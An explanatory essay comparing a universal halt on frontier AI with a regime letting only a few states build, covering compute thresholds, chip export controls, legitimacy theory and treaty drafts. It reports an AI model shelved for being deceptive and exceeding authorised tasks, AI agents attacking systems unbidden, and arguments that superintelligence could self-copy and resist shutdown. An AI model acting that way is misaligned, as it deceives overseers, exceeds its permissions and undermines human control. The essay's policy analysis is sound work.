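# A Global Halt on Frontier AI Compared with Letting Only a Few States Build

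## The two arrangements and why they are compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Many researchers think it could end in catastrophe, and some have proposed treaties to restrict it. The proposals differ in whom they would restrict.

Suppose diplomats ask Brazil to promise never to build frontier AI. In one version, the United States and China keep building. In the other, they make the same promise and let in the same inspectors.

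Brazil would give up building frontier AI under either arrangement, but only under a global halt would every other country give it up too. Supporters of a global halt say it is both safer and fairer than letting a few states build. They add that anyone who defends letting a few states build should have to show that it is better than a global halt, because being better than unrestricted development is too low a standard. Critics reply that nobody could enforce a global halt, so it isn't a real alternative.

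### Terms

The largest worry about frontier AI is that it leads to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this survey in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

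That definition of superintelligence is hard to use in a treaty, because nobody can measure "greatly exceeds" in a system that nobody has built. The draft's own legal definition is an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which inspectors can't safely test for either. Treaty designers therefore tend to regulate an input to AI that inspectors can count.

The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount above which a treaty would require training to be monitored or forbid it. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and a ban above 10^24. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their ban would have covered it. A threshold is only a proxy for danger. A fixed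 threshold allows more capable systems over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute.

Verification is how parties check that others keep an agreement. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings, meaning hardware as fast as 16 Nvidia H100s, chips that many companies use to train AI. That hardware would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations at full speed, which real training never reaches. Inspectors who know where the large clusters of chips are would therefore know roughly who could break the rule.

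### Who may build, who is inspected and who decides

An exclusive regime is an arrangement under which only a few states may develop frontier AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the most careful description of one, which it calls NPT+ after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. NPT+ would keep the technology from spreading to states that do not have it, set rules or norms among the member states, and compensate the states outside, perhaps by giving them access to the members' systems over the internet.

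Inspections and export controls in such a regime fall mainly on outsiders. Club members might tell each other little more than their military doctrines. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a strength, because great powers have not so far accepted inspections as invasive as those they ask of others. Club members also make the decisions, and sometimes a single country does, as when the United States imposed its controls on advanced chips without needing anyone's full consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the regime would split the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and they think this is probably unavoidable.

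The pattern of letting only a few states build comes from nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Five states qualify. They are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and the only countries the treaty allows to possess nuclear weapons, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Every other party promises never to acquire such weapons and opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty does not require the five to accept these inspections. In exchange, the others get a right to peaceful nuclear technology,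 and all parties, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any one of the five can block an amendment. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the division between the two classes of state has no end date. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining and North Korea built them after signing. In May 2026 a third review conference in a row ended without an agreed document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states afterwards that they were wrong to expect others to keep their commitments while neglecting their own.

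The treaties on biological and chemical weapons take the other form, in which every party, strong or weak, accepts the same ban. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page reports that 189 states have accepted the ban on biological weapons.

A universal halt would apply that form to AI. No state could develop AI beyond a set limit, and every state, including the United States and China, would submit to inspection. But states may not have an equal say in decisions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and at the start its only members are the United States and China, each with a veto. American and Chinese inspectors must also give written approval for the larger training runs that the draft still allows, wherever they take place. Brazil would be under the same prohibition as the two powers but would have much less say in how it works. Someone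 who objects to an exclusive regime because it ranks states would have to address the same problem in a halt of this design, though a different council could reduce it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss an international monopoly, in which a single body controls the most advanced technology. This differs from both an exclusive regime and a halt, but it could follow a halt, since Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their halt.

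### What a baseline does

How good an arrangement looks depends on the baseline, which is the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrestrained race carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, an exclusive regime 10%, and a universal halt that holds 4%. The same exclusive regime then halves the risk compared with the race, but makes it two and a half times as large compared with the halt.

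The same thing happens when the question is how Brazil fares. Compared with a race, Brazil signs away the right to build something it probably could not afford to build anyway. In return it gets fewer racers, and perhaps cheap access to what the club makes. That could be a decent deal. Compared with a halt, Brazil makes an identical promise, carries the risk of experiments in two foreign countries whose laboratories it cannot inspect, and watches the gap in power widen. (It might also miss out on medicines and income that a halt would delay for everybody, so the comparison does not all run one way.)

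People often choose a baseline without saying so. Someone who begins with "the race is already on" has chosen the race as the baseline, while someone who asks why any country should get to build superintelligence has usually chosen a world in which none does. The 4% figure above assumes a halt that holds. Whether a halt that might not hold can serve as a baseline at all is probably the hardest question in the dispute.

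### When an institution has to answer to a better alternative

Political theorists faced a version of this problem well before anyone proposed AI treaties. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) asked when bodies such as the World Trade Organization or the Security Council have a right to rule. A body has this right, in their sense, if it is morally justified in making rules and those under the rules have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule.

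They deliberately chose a standard lower than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone withheld support until an institution was perfectly just, no institutions would be left to make the world less unjust. But they denied that a state's signature is enough to meet that standard. A weak state that would suffer badly by staying out of the World Trade Organization has not joined it voluntarily in any strong sense. The same would be true of Brazil if refusing to sign meant losing its supply of advanced chips.

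Buchanan and Keohane proposed three criteria in place of consent alone. One of them, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, above all in violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, basic liberty and subsistence. An exclusive regime does not obviously fail this criterion, because unequal rights between states are different from violations of human rights. Buchanan and Keohane concede that the criterion does not answer the familiar complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions unfairly. It would count against the regime if its members knowingly exposed everyone else to a serious risk of death, though whether imposing a risk violates a right is contested.

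Comparative benefit is the criterion that matters most for AI. An institution earns support by providing benefits that people cannot get otherwise, and its legitimacy comes into question if another institution would do significantly better. That alternative has to be "feasible, accessible without excessive transition costs", and morally acceptable. An unrestrained race is not an institution, so an exclusive regime that does better than the race has met only the less demanding part of this test. The criterion is the theory's best support for judging the regime against a halt.

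This support is conditional, and it is the halt, as the challenger, that has to meet the conditions. A slightly better halt would not be enough. Neither would a much better one that was unachievable, or one whose introduction did so much damage, say to the chip industry or to relations between the great powers, that the gain disappeared. Buchanan and Keohane add that what people may expect of an institution depends partly on "whether there are acceptable, feasible alternatives to it". They even allow that an institution might fail one or two of the criteria and still be legitimate, provided that no feasible alternative exists, that having no institution would be bad enough, and that the institution is able and willing to correct its faults. That passage gives defenders of the exclusive regime strong support. Both sides can therefore use the theory, and they disagree about what counts as feasible.

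Institutional integrity concerns the gap between what an institution professes and what it does. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program in Iraq, in which more than half of the participating companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his circle. They would also presume an institution illegitimate if its own procedures predictably defeat its goals. If a few states reserved frontier AI to themselves in the name of safety and then raced one another to superintelligence, they would clearly lack integrity in this sense. Nakamitsu makes the same kind of complaint about the nuclear powers.

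Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to support is stronger the more of the criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. They also warn that outsiders often lack the facts to apply the criteria, including facts about how the alternatives would turn out. This problem is severe for AI. Buchanan and Keohane were mostly thinking of institutions with a record, but neither a universal halt nor a full exclusive regime for AI exists. Anyone who compares the two is therefore comparing untested designs, with some help from the history of other weapons.

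### Three positions

People who would let a few states build start from the history of governing powerful military technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, among multilateral approaches, only nonproliferation combined with norms of use has a strong precedent, and they think it may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. But they write that nonproliferation is not enough if the incentive to take risks for a more powerful system never fades.

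Supporters of a global halt base their case on the danger of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere, so a halt that only the cautious observe would just let others take the lead. They do not claim that governments are ready to sign an agreement.

The last position is that stopping everyone is impossible, whatever its merits. Emery-Xu and colleagues supply much of the evidence, finding no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, also argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. Among other models, it proposes an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian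 uses.

Someone who thinks a halt is impossible need not favour letting only a few states build. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear model for AI as a distraction from practical rules for particular sectors. On that view, an arrangement limited to a few states fails too, even if a halt cannot work.

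## The case for letting a few states keep building

Supporters of an exclusive regime argue that a few states already build frontier AI and won't stop, so the practical task is to keep the number of builders small and make sure they are careful. They rarely argue that these states deserve the technology. The most developed version of this view is NPT+, the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

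### How NPT+ would work

NPT+ starts by limiting development to a club of major powers. Algorithms and data are hard to control because people can easily copy, share or steal them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical and the best ones come from a very narrow supply chain. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Training a frontier system also takes far more computing power than running one, so few organisations can do it. The club can therefore focus on tracking a few goods as they cross borders, perhaps by keeping a ledger of advanced chips or putting location trackers on them.

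The members don't strictly need a treaty for this. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states informally exchange information and police transfers of weapons and their precursors to states outside the group. A treaty still has advantages, because states suffer politically for breaking one and it can bind countries outside the club as well as the members.

The members then agree on deliberately light rules or norms among themselves. These mostly cover how the major powers use AI, and they leave those powers in "a limited competition" with no cap on the data centres they may build.

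Finally, the members compensate everyone else. They could keep frontier systems on their own servers and let outsiders use them through an application programming interface (API), so that users send requests over the internet and get results without holding the system. A hospital in São Paulo could have a frontier system read its scans without Brazil having a copy to modify. Similarly, states without nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a formal guarantee to share the benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race, which would leave fewer racers cutting corners. They think the excluded states may want security guarantees too.

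API access also avoids handing the technology itself to people who would misuse it, so the members compensate outsiders and control them by the same means. But whoever runs the servers can switch off the service, so API access is weaker compensation than a nuclear reactor, which at least stays in the country when relations worsen.

### Why it might be easier than a halt

A club can begin without asking everyone. Countries that make chips can restrict exports whether or not the buyers agree, whereas a universal halt needs the consent of the very states with the most to give up. Great powers also tend to like nonproliferation because it protects their lead. They fear limits on themselves, in case a rival cheats or captures the institution that enforces them. (Emery-Xu and colleagues add that great powers have never clearly accepted such limits on a comparable technology.)

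Inspection is also less of an obstacle. Customs officers can count goods at a border without learning how anyone uses them inside the country. When only a few states could have committed a violation, it is easier to identify the violator. Members can also learn a good deal about each other through ordinary spying.

A country also has less to gain by secretly building frontier AI if several states already have it than if it breaks a global halt and has the technology to itself. Similarly, a tenth country acquiring nuclear weapons would change the balance of power much less than the first one did.

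These are real advantages, but they depend partly on what counts as cheating. Suppose an American laboratory secretly trains a system far more dangerous than any before it. That would violate a universal halt but might not violate NPT+, although the danger to Brazil would be the same. NPT+ needs fewer inspections because inspectors would mostly stay out of the laboratories where the worst accidents could happen. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept much of this, writing that many of AI's most severe dangers arise during development and that verified limits on development would address more of the risk.

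They also have an argument against a halt that doesn't depend on whether anyone could enforce it. Frontier AI may favour whoever is already largest, in which case the leaders will pull further ahead and become harder to catch. A developer with a comfortable lead has less reason to skimp on safety. A cap on development holds the leaders back while the others catch up. In the extreme case, it would produce the largest possible number of competitors on the edge of a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat. Supporters of a halt may find this harder to answer than the usual complaint about enforcement. But it is a better argument for one dominant state than for a club, because if the United States and China are close rivals, they will be racing near parity inside NPT+ too.

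### Earning access to chips

NPT+ limits frontier AI development to roughly the states already doing it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting other countries qualify to join them. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that an international AI agency had not certified. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its own developers to the agency's standards and keep track of its chips. A country that failed could fix the problem and apply again.

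The threat should work because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. It also needs few enforcers, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most trade would carry on as before, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are of this kind.

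Belfield concedes that critics may accuse his agreement, like the NPT, of creating an "unfair divide". He replies that American export controls already cut some countries off entirely, while his agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. That is a fair point against the status quo, but it gives no reason to prefer his agreement to a halt.

He also considers a joint project in which the United States, its democratic allies and Western companies would pool their money to train frontier systems. The chips would be in the United States, and the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. If the project went well, chip makers might give it priority for their best chips for a time, or eventually sell them only to the project. Brazil could then be unable to buy those chips even if it passed every inspection.

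Belfield rates this allied project above a private or national one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, and below both for feasibility. But he is comparing "different Western projects". He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, and he doesn't rate a halt, so his ratings can't show whether the allied project would be better than a halt.

### Keeping chips from rogue actors

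*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would exclude far fewer countries, at least on paper. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The main worry about these actors is that AI could help them make biological weapons or attack power grids, where defence is much slower than attack. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country.

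Brazil could presumably go on buying, since it is neither a terrorist group nor a pariah. The great powers face a different restraint, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to build superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the project, initially by hacking and at worst by bombing the data centres, and this threat would deter every state from trying. They think this standoff already exists by default and could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

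So their plan gives no state a recognised right to build superintelligence. In this respect it resembles a halt, but one enforced mainly by sabotage. They also want inspections, partly to prevent states from bombing data centres that only run chatbots. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could check on the other. They also reject an American monopoly, because China would not passively let it happen.

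The plan is unequal because only some states can carry out the threat of sabotage. China could plausibly sabotage an American project, but Brazil probably couldn't, so it would depend on China's judgment of what was too dangerous. It is also somewhat unclear who counts as a "rogue actor." Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the smuggling they want to stop with a facility in Singapore that illegally sends chips to China, a major power rather than a small pariah state.

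### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American frontier AI company, has written about the benefits of AI since *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026) described it in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* as a warning about imminent risks. By September he wanted the industry to slow down.

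Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. He said this did not mean halting. He argued that if companies had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk without the United States losing its lead.

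*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give the evaluators access. The law would also pace frontier development generally and set a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. Amodei had warned in September that this process, left unchecked, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. The November essay also disclosed a delay in training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

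Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building if it ever stopped believing this last point. The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt that only democracies observe, but a much weaker one if China observes it too. In that case, Amodei has to rely on the difficulty of verification or on his other two reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part of his case more than he argues for it.

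Amodei also has an obvious interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to pace and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may still be right, but this is a good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to decide when building is safe. His call for legislation partly addresses this concern.

Emery-Xu and colleagues are the most open of these writers about unequal rights, which they defend as necessary for a workable arrangement but don't claim are fair. Belfield defends an inequality that a country can escape by regulating well, though his allied project would partly remove that option. Hendrycks and colleagues only imply unequal rights between ordinary states. Amodei says openly that the type of government matters, but his claim is about who reaches powerful AI first, not who may ever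 build it. A democracy with no frontier company, such as Brazil, has no obvious part in his plan. Whether any of these proposals amounts to permanent subordination is a question about fairness.

These writers also disagree about China. NPT+ would leave China free to build as a member of the club, while Belfield and Amodei want democracies to stay ahead of it. NPT+ looked easy because it lets the great powers keep their position, and a club that excludes China would lose that advantage.

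### Exclusion through chip controls

American policy has treated China as an outsider since October 2022. Export controls issued that month aimed to stop China from buying or making advanced data-centre chips, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this too. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

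The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips may struggle to replace them. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that a Chinese supply chain for such chips was years, if not decades, away. The controls may therefore slow Chinese developers considerably, even if they don't stop them.

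The United States now requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers will divert them. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule excludes qualifying buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. So an American cloud company might fill a data centre outside São Paulo with these chips without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor would have to apply for one.

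A licence requirement is not a ban, and officials say they are worried about smuggling, not about Brazil building superintelligence. Still, the requirement roughly matches the first part of NPT+ without the rest. Brazil has signed nothing and received no guarantee of access in return. The leading powers have made little more than a start on norms among themselves, such as the agreement between Washington and Beijing to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

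### Where its own authors see weakness

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries outside the club to bear real economic costs and to protest unless someone compensates them. Companies inside the club will also want to sell to customers outside it. After the Cold War, CoCom, the strict Western system of export controls, gave way to the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Nonproliferation may therefore need the most work when the danger seems to be fading and nobody wants to fund that work.

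The pressure would be worst if ordinary businesses needed the same chips that train frontier AI. In that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues think a regime based on restricting chips would be difficult or impossible to build. Belfield says these chips are a tiny share of all chips, which is reassuring up to a point. But he also says that countries need them to run AI at scale, so going without them should do more harm as more of the economy comes to depend on AI.

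Members may undermine the rules. Great powers tend to arm their allies and ignore the violations. They also become less willing to maintain the promises and threats that make outsiders comply. On this account, the NPT worked because the United States gave it about the same priority as rebuilding Europe and managing the Cold War. An AI club would need a similar commitment for decades.

Monitoring could fail too. South Africa built nuclear weapons undetected, and apart from the chips, AI is probably harder to track than nuclear technology. Running a stolen model also takes much less hardware than training it did. If models leak easily, NPT+ would need the extensive monitoring it was supposed to avoid. Partial exclusion is also dangerous, because a country with too few chips may cut corners on safety to keep up. Controls that slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them could have this effect.

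The most serious weakness is the assumption that the members will eventually lose interest in taking risks. This more or less happened with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, one more warhead added little, and they could agree to limit their arsenals. NPT+ might be enough for AI if researchers learn to make some class of systems reliably do what their developers intend, and if states see little reason to go beyond that class for a modest gain in power. But if a riskier system always promises a large advantage, a small club only postpones the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option, but they also say it would be insufficient in this second case, which they find plausible.

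Recent evidence suggests that the condition on which NPT+ depends doesn't hold now, though it doesn't prove that the incentive will stay high forever. Amodei reports that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026 because AI is helping to build AI. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a risk of losing control of 10% or more. By comparison, they note, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

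A club of states that are allowed to build doesn't restrain its own members, but sabotage and pacing are two ways to do so. Sabotage needs constant spying and could start a war. Pacing needs evaluators inside the leading companies and, if it is to include China, some way for each side to check the other. Great powers dislike such intrusive inspection, and avoiding it was one of the main reasons to prefer a club to a halt.

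## The case that a halt for everyone is safer

Supporters of a universal halt think a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape its builders' control, whoever built it. If they are right, an exclusive regime restrains the wrong countries. NPT+ would stop Brazil, which is far from building superintelligence, and let the United States and China continue.

### Why a permitted builder endangers everyone

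The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers have computers adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until a system performs well, rather than writing it line by line. As Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the weights why a system made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. The problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend is called alignment, and supporters of a halt think nobody is close to solving it for superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with present methods.

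The next premise is that the harm would reach every country. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown, so nothing would confine it to the country that built it. Scher and colleagues point out that the world has lived with four countries getting nuclear weapons despite the NPT. They think it could not live with even one superintelligence built outside an agreement, and they put the danger on a par with a mass thermonuclear exchange.

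Finally, the argument assumes that it matters little who builds frontier AI, because even a careful democracy with honest inspectors would be using methods that don't work.

This last assumption is the weakest. If a careful laboratory ran a tenth of the risk of a careless one, it would matter a great deal which laboratories had permission. (NPT+ doesn't choose its members for their care, though Belfield's certification scheme comes closer to doing so.)

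The number of builders may matter too. Suppose each builder independently has the same chance p of causing a global catastrophe. With n builders, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 65% with ten builders and 19% with two, so allowing only two removes most of the danger. If p is 90%, the chance is still 99% with two builders, and only a halt for everyone would help much. Real builders aren't independent, because they use similar methods and probably share the same flaws. Allowing only a few to build therefore reduces the risk less than the formula suggests, since eight extra builders add little risk if all ten would fail or succeed together.

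Even if any builder endangers everyone, two builders may be much less dangerous than ten. But two are still more dangerous than none, so a halt for everyone would be safer if it held.

### Whether developers can align their models

How large p is depends mostly on alignment, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

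It is reassuring that the tests caught the problem and that OpenAI gave up a launch because of it. But OpenAI had already built the model when it found the fault. Finding a fault that late is tolerable when people can simply stop using the system, but it would be much less tolerable with a superintelligence, which is why Scher and colleagues want limits that apply before training and not just before release.

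Developers also need alignment training to carry over to new situations, since training can't cover everything a superintelligence would encounter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that this sometimes happens in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test and not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

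Others at Anthropic are less encouraged. Writing for the team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This evidence suggests that leading developers can't yet reliably predict how their models will behave in new situations, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a few permitted builders being careful. It falls far short of proving that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and people can still correct or withdraw the models in question.

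Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Someone who accepts odds like these has good reason to want a halt, but if no halt is available, a club of two could still be a big improvement on a race among ten.

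### If the main danger is misuse

An exclusive regime looks much better if the main danger is misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a virus with a model's help. Misuse becomes more likely as more people get access to dangerous systems, and an exclusive regime restricts access. According to Miotti, the United States had already tried a version of this by June 2026, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities, and Anthropic disabled both. Such a ban at least addresses the risk that somebody abroad will misuse a model, but it does nothing to prevent Anthropic from losing control of one in California.

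In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four possible futures for AI on each kind of risk. One is a US national project, an exclusive regime with a single member, in which the American government races to build superintelligence and then to control everyone else's AI. Another of the futures, "threat of sabotage", is close to the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. "Lock-in", one of the risks, means the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

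| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the national project as equal to the halt on misuse and worse in every other category. These ratings are their own judgments, and both of them favour a halt. The ratings also assume that the halt works, though they list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. They didn't rate a club of rivals like NPT+, which would presumably share the national project's high risk rating for loss of control, since its members would go on building.

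A halt wouldn't remove the misuse risk that already exists. If people can still use today's models, some will keep using them to break into computers. Governments would still have to restrict access to the most dangerous models, so a sensible halt would probably include some of the exclusive regime's methods.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. His *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that if the United States stopped first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking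 an advantage. He considered exempting systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters at all. He also wanted a limit on training compute that would fall over the years as methods improved.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, helped to draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power.

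The demand became shorter and far more popular in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives its full text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both signed. The statement exempts no state, but it leaves out most of what a treaty would have to settle, including how to recognise superintelligence before somebody builds it, which presumably made it easier to sign.

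By June 2026 Miotti was presenting a ban as a matter of national interest. He wrote that no country has an interest in any actor building superintelligence, "including itself". Supporters of an exclusive regime could accept that claim about other actors, but not about the country itself. Browne makes the same argument as Miotti and suggests that Britain should ban superintelligence at home, then gather a coalition to ban it everywhere.

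Some politicians have taken up the idea. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The same month, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, alongside a pause on advanced AI (Axios, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). His bill with Representative Greg Casar would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Both proposals are for national laws, which, on MIRI's view of the danger, are worth having mainly as a step towards an international one.

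### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the fullest design for a halt. Its main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
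| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored buildings |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

The draft limits compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave a margin for error. The lower threshold, 10^22 operations, is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach it, so anyone is unlikely to do so by accident.

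The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can stop people from improving them much, because large improvements need a lot of chips.

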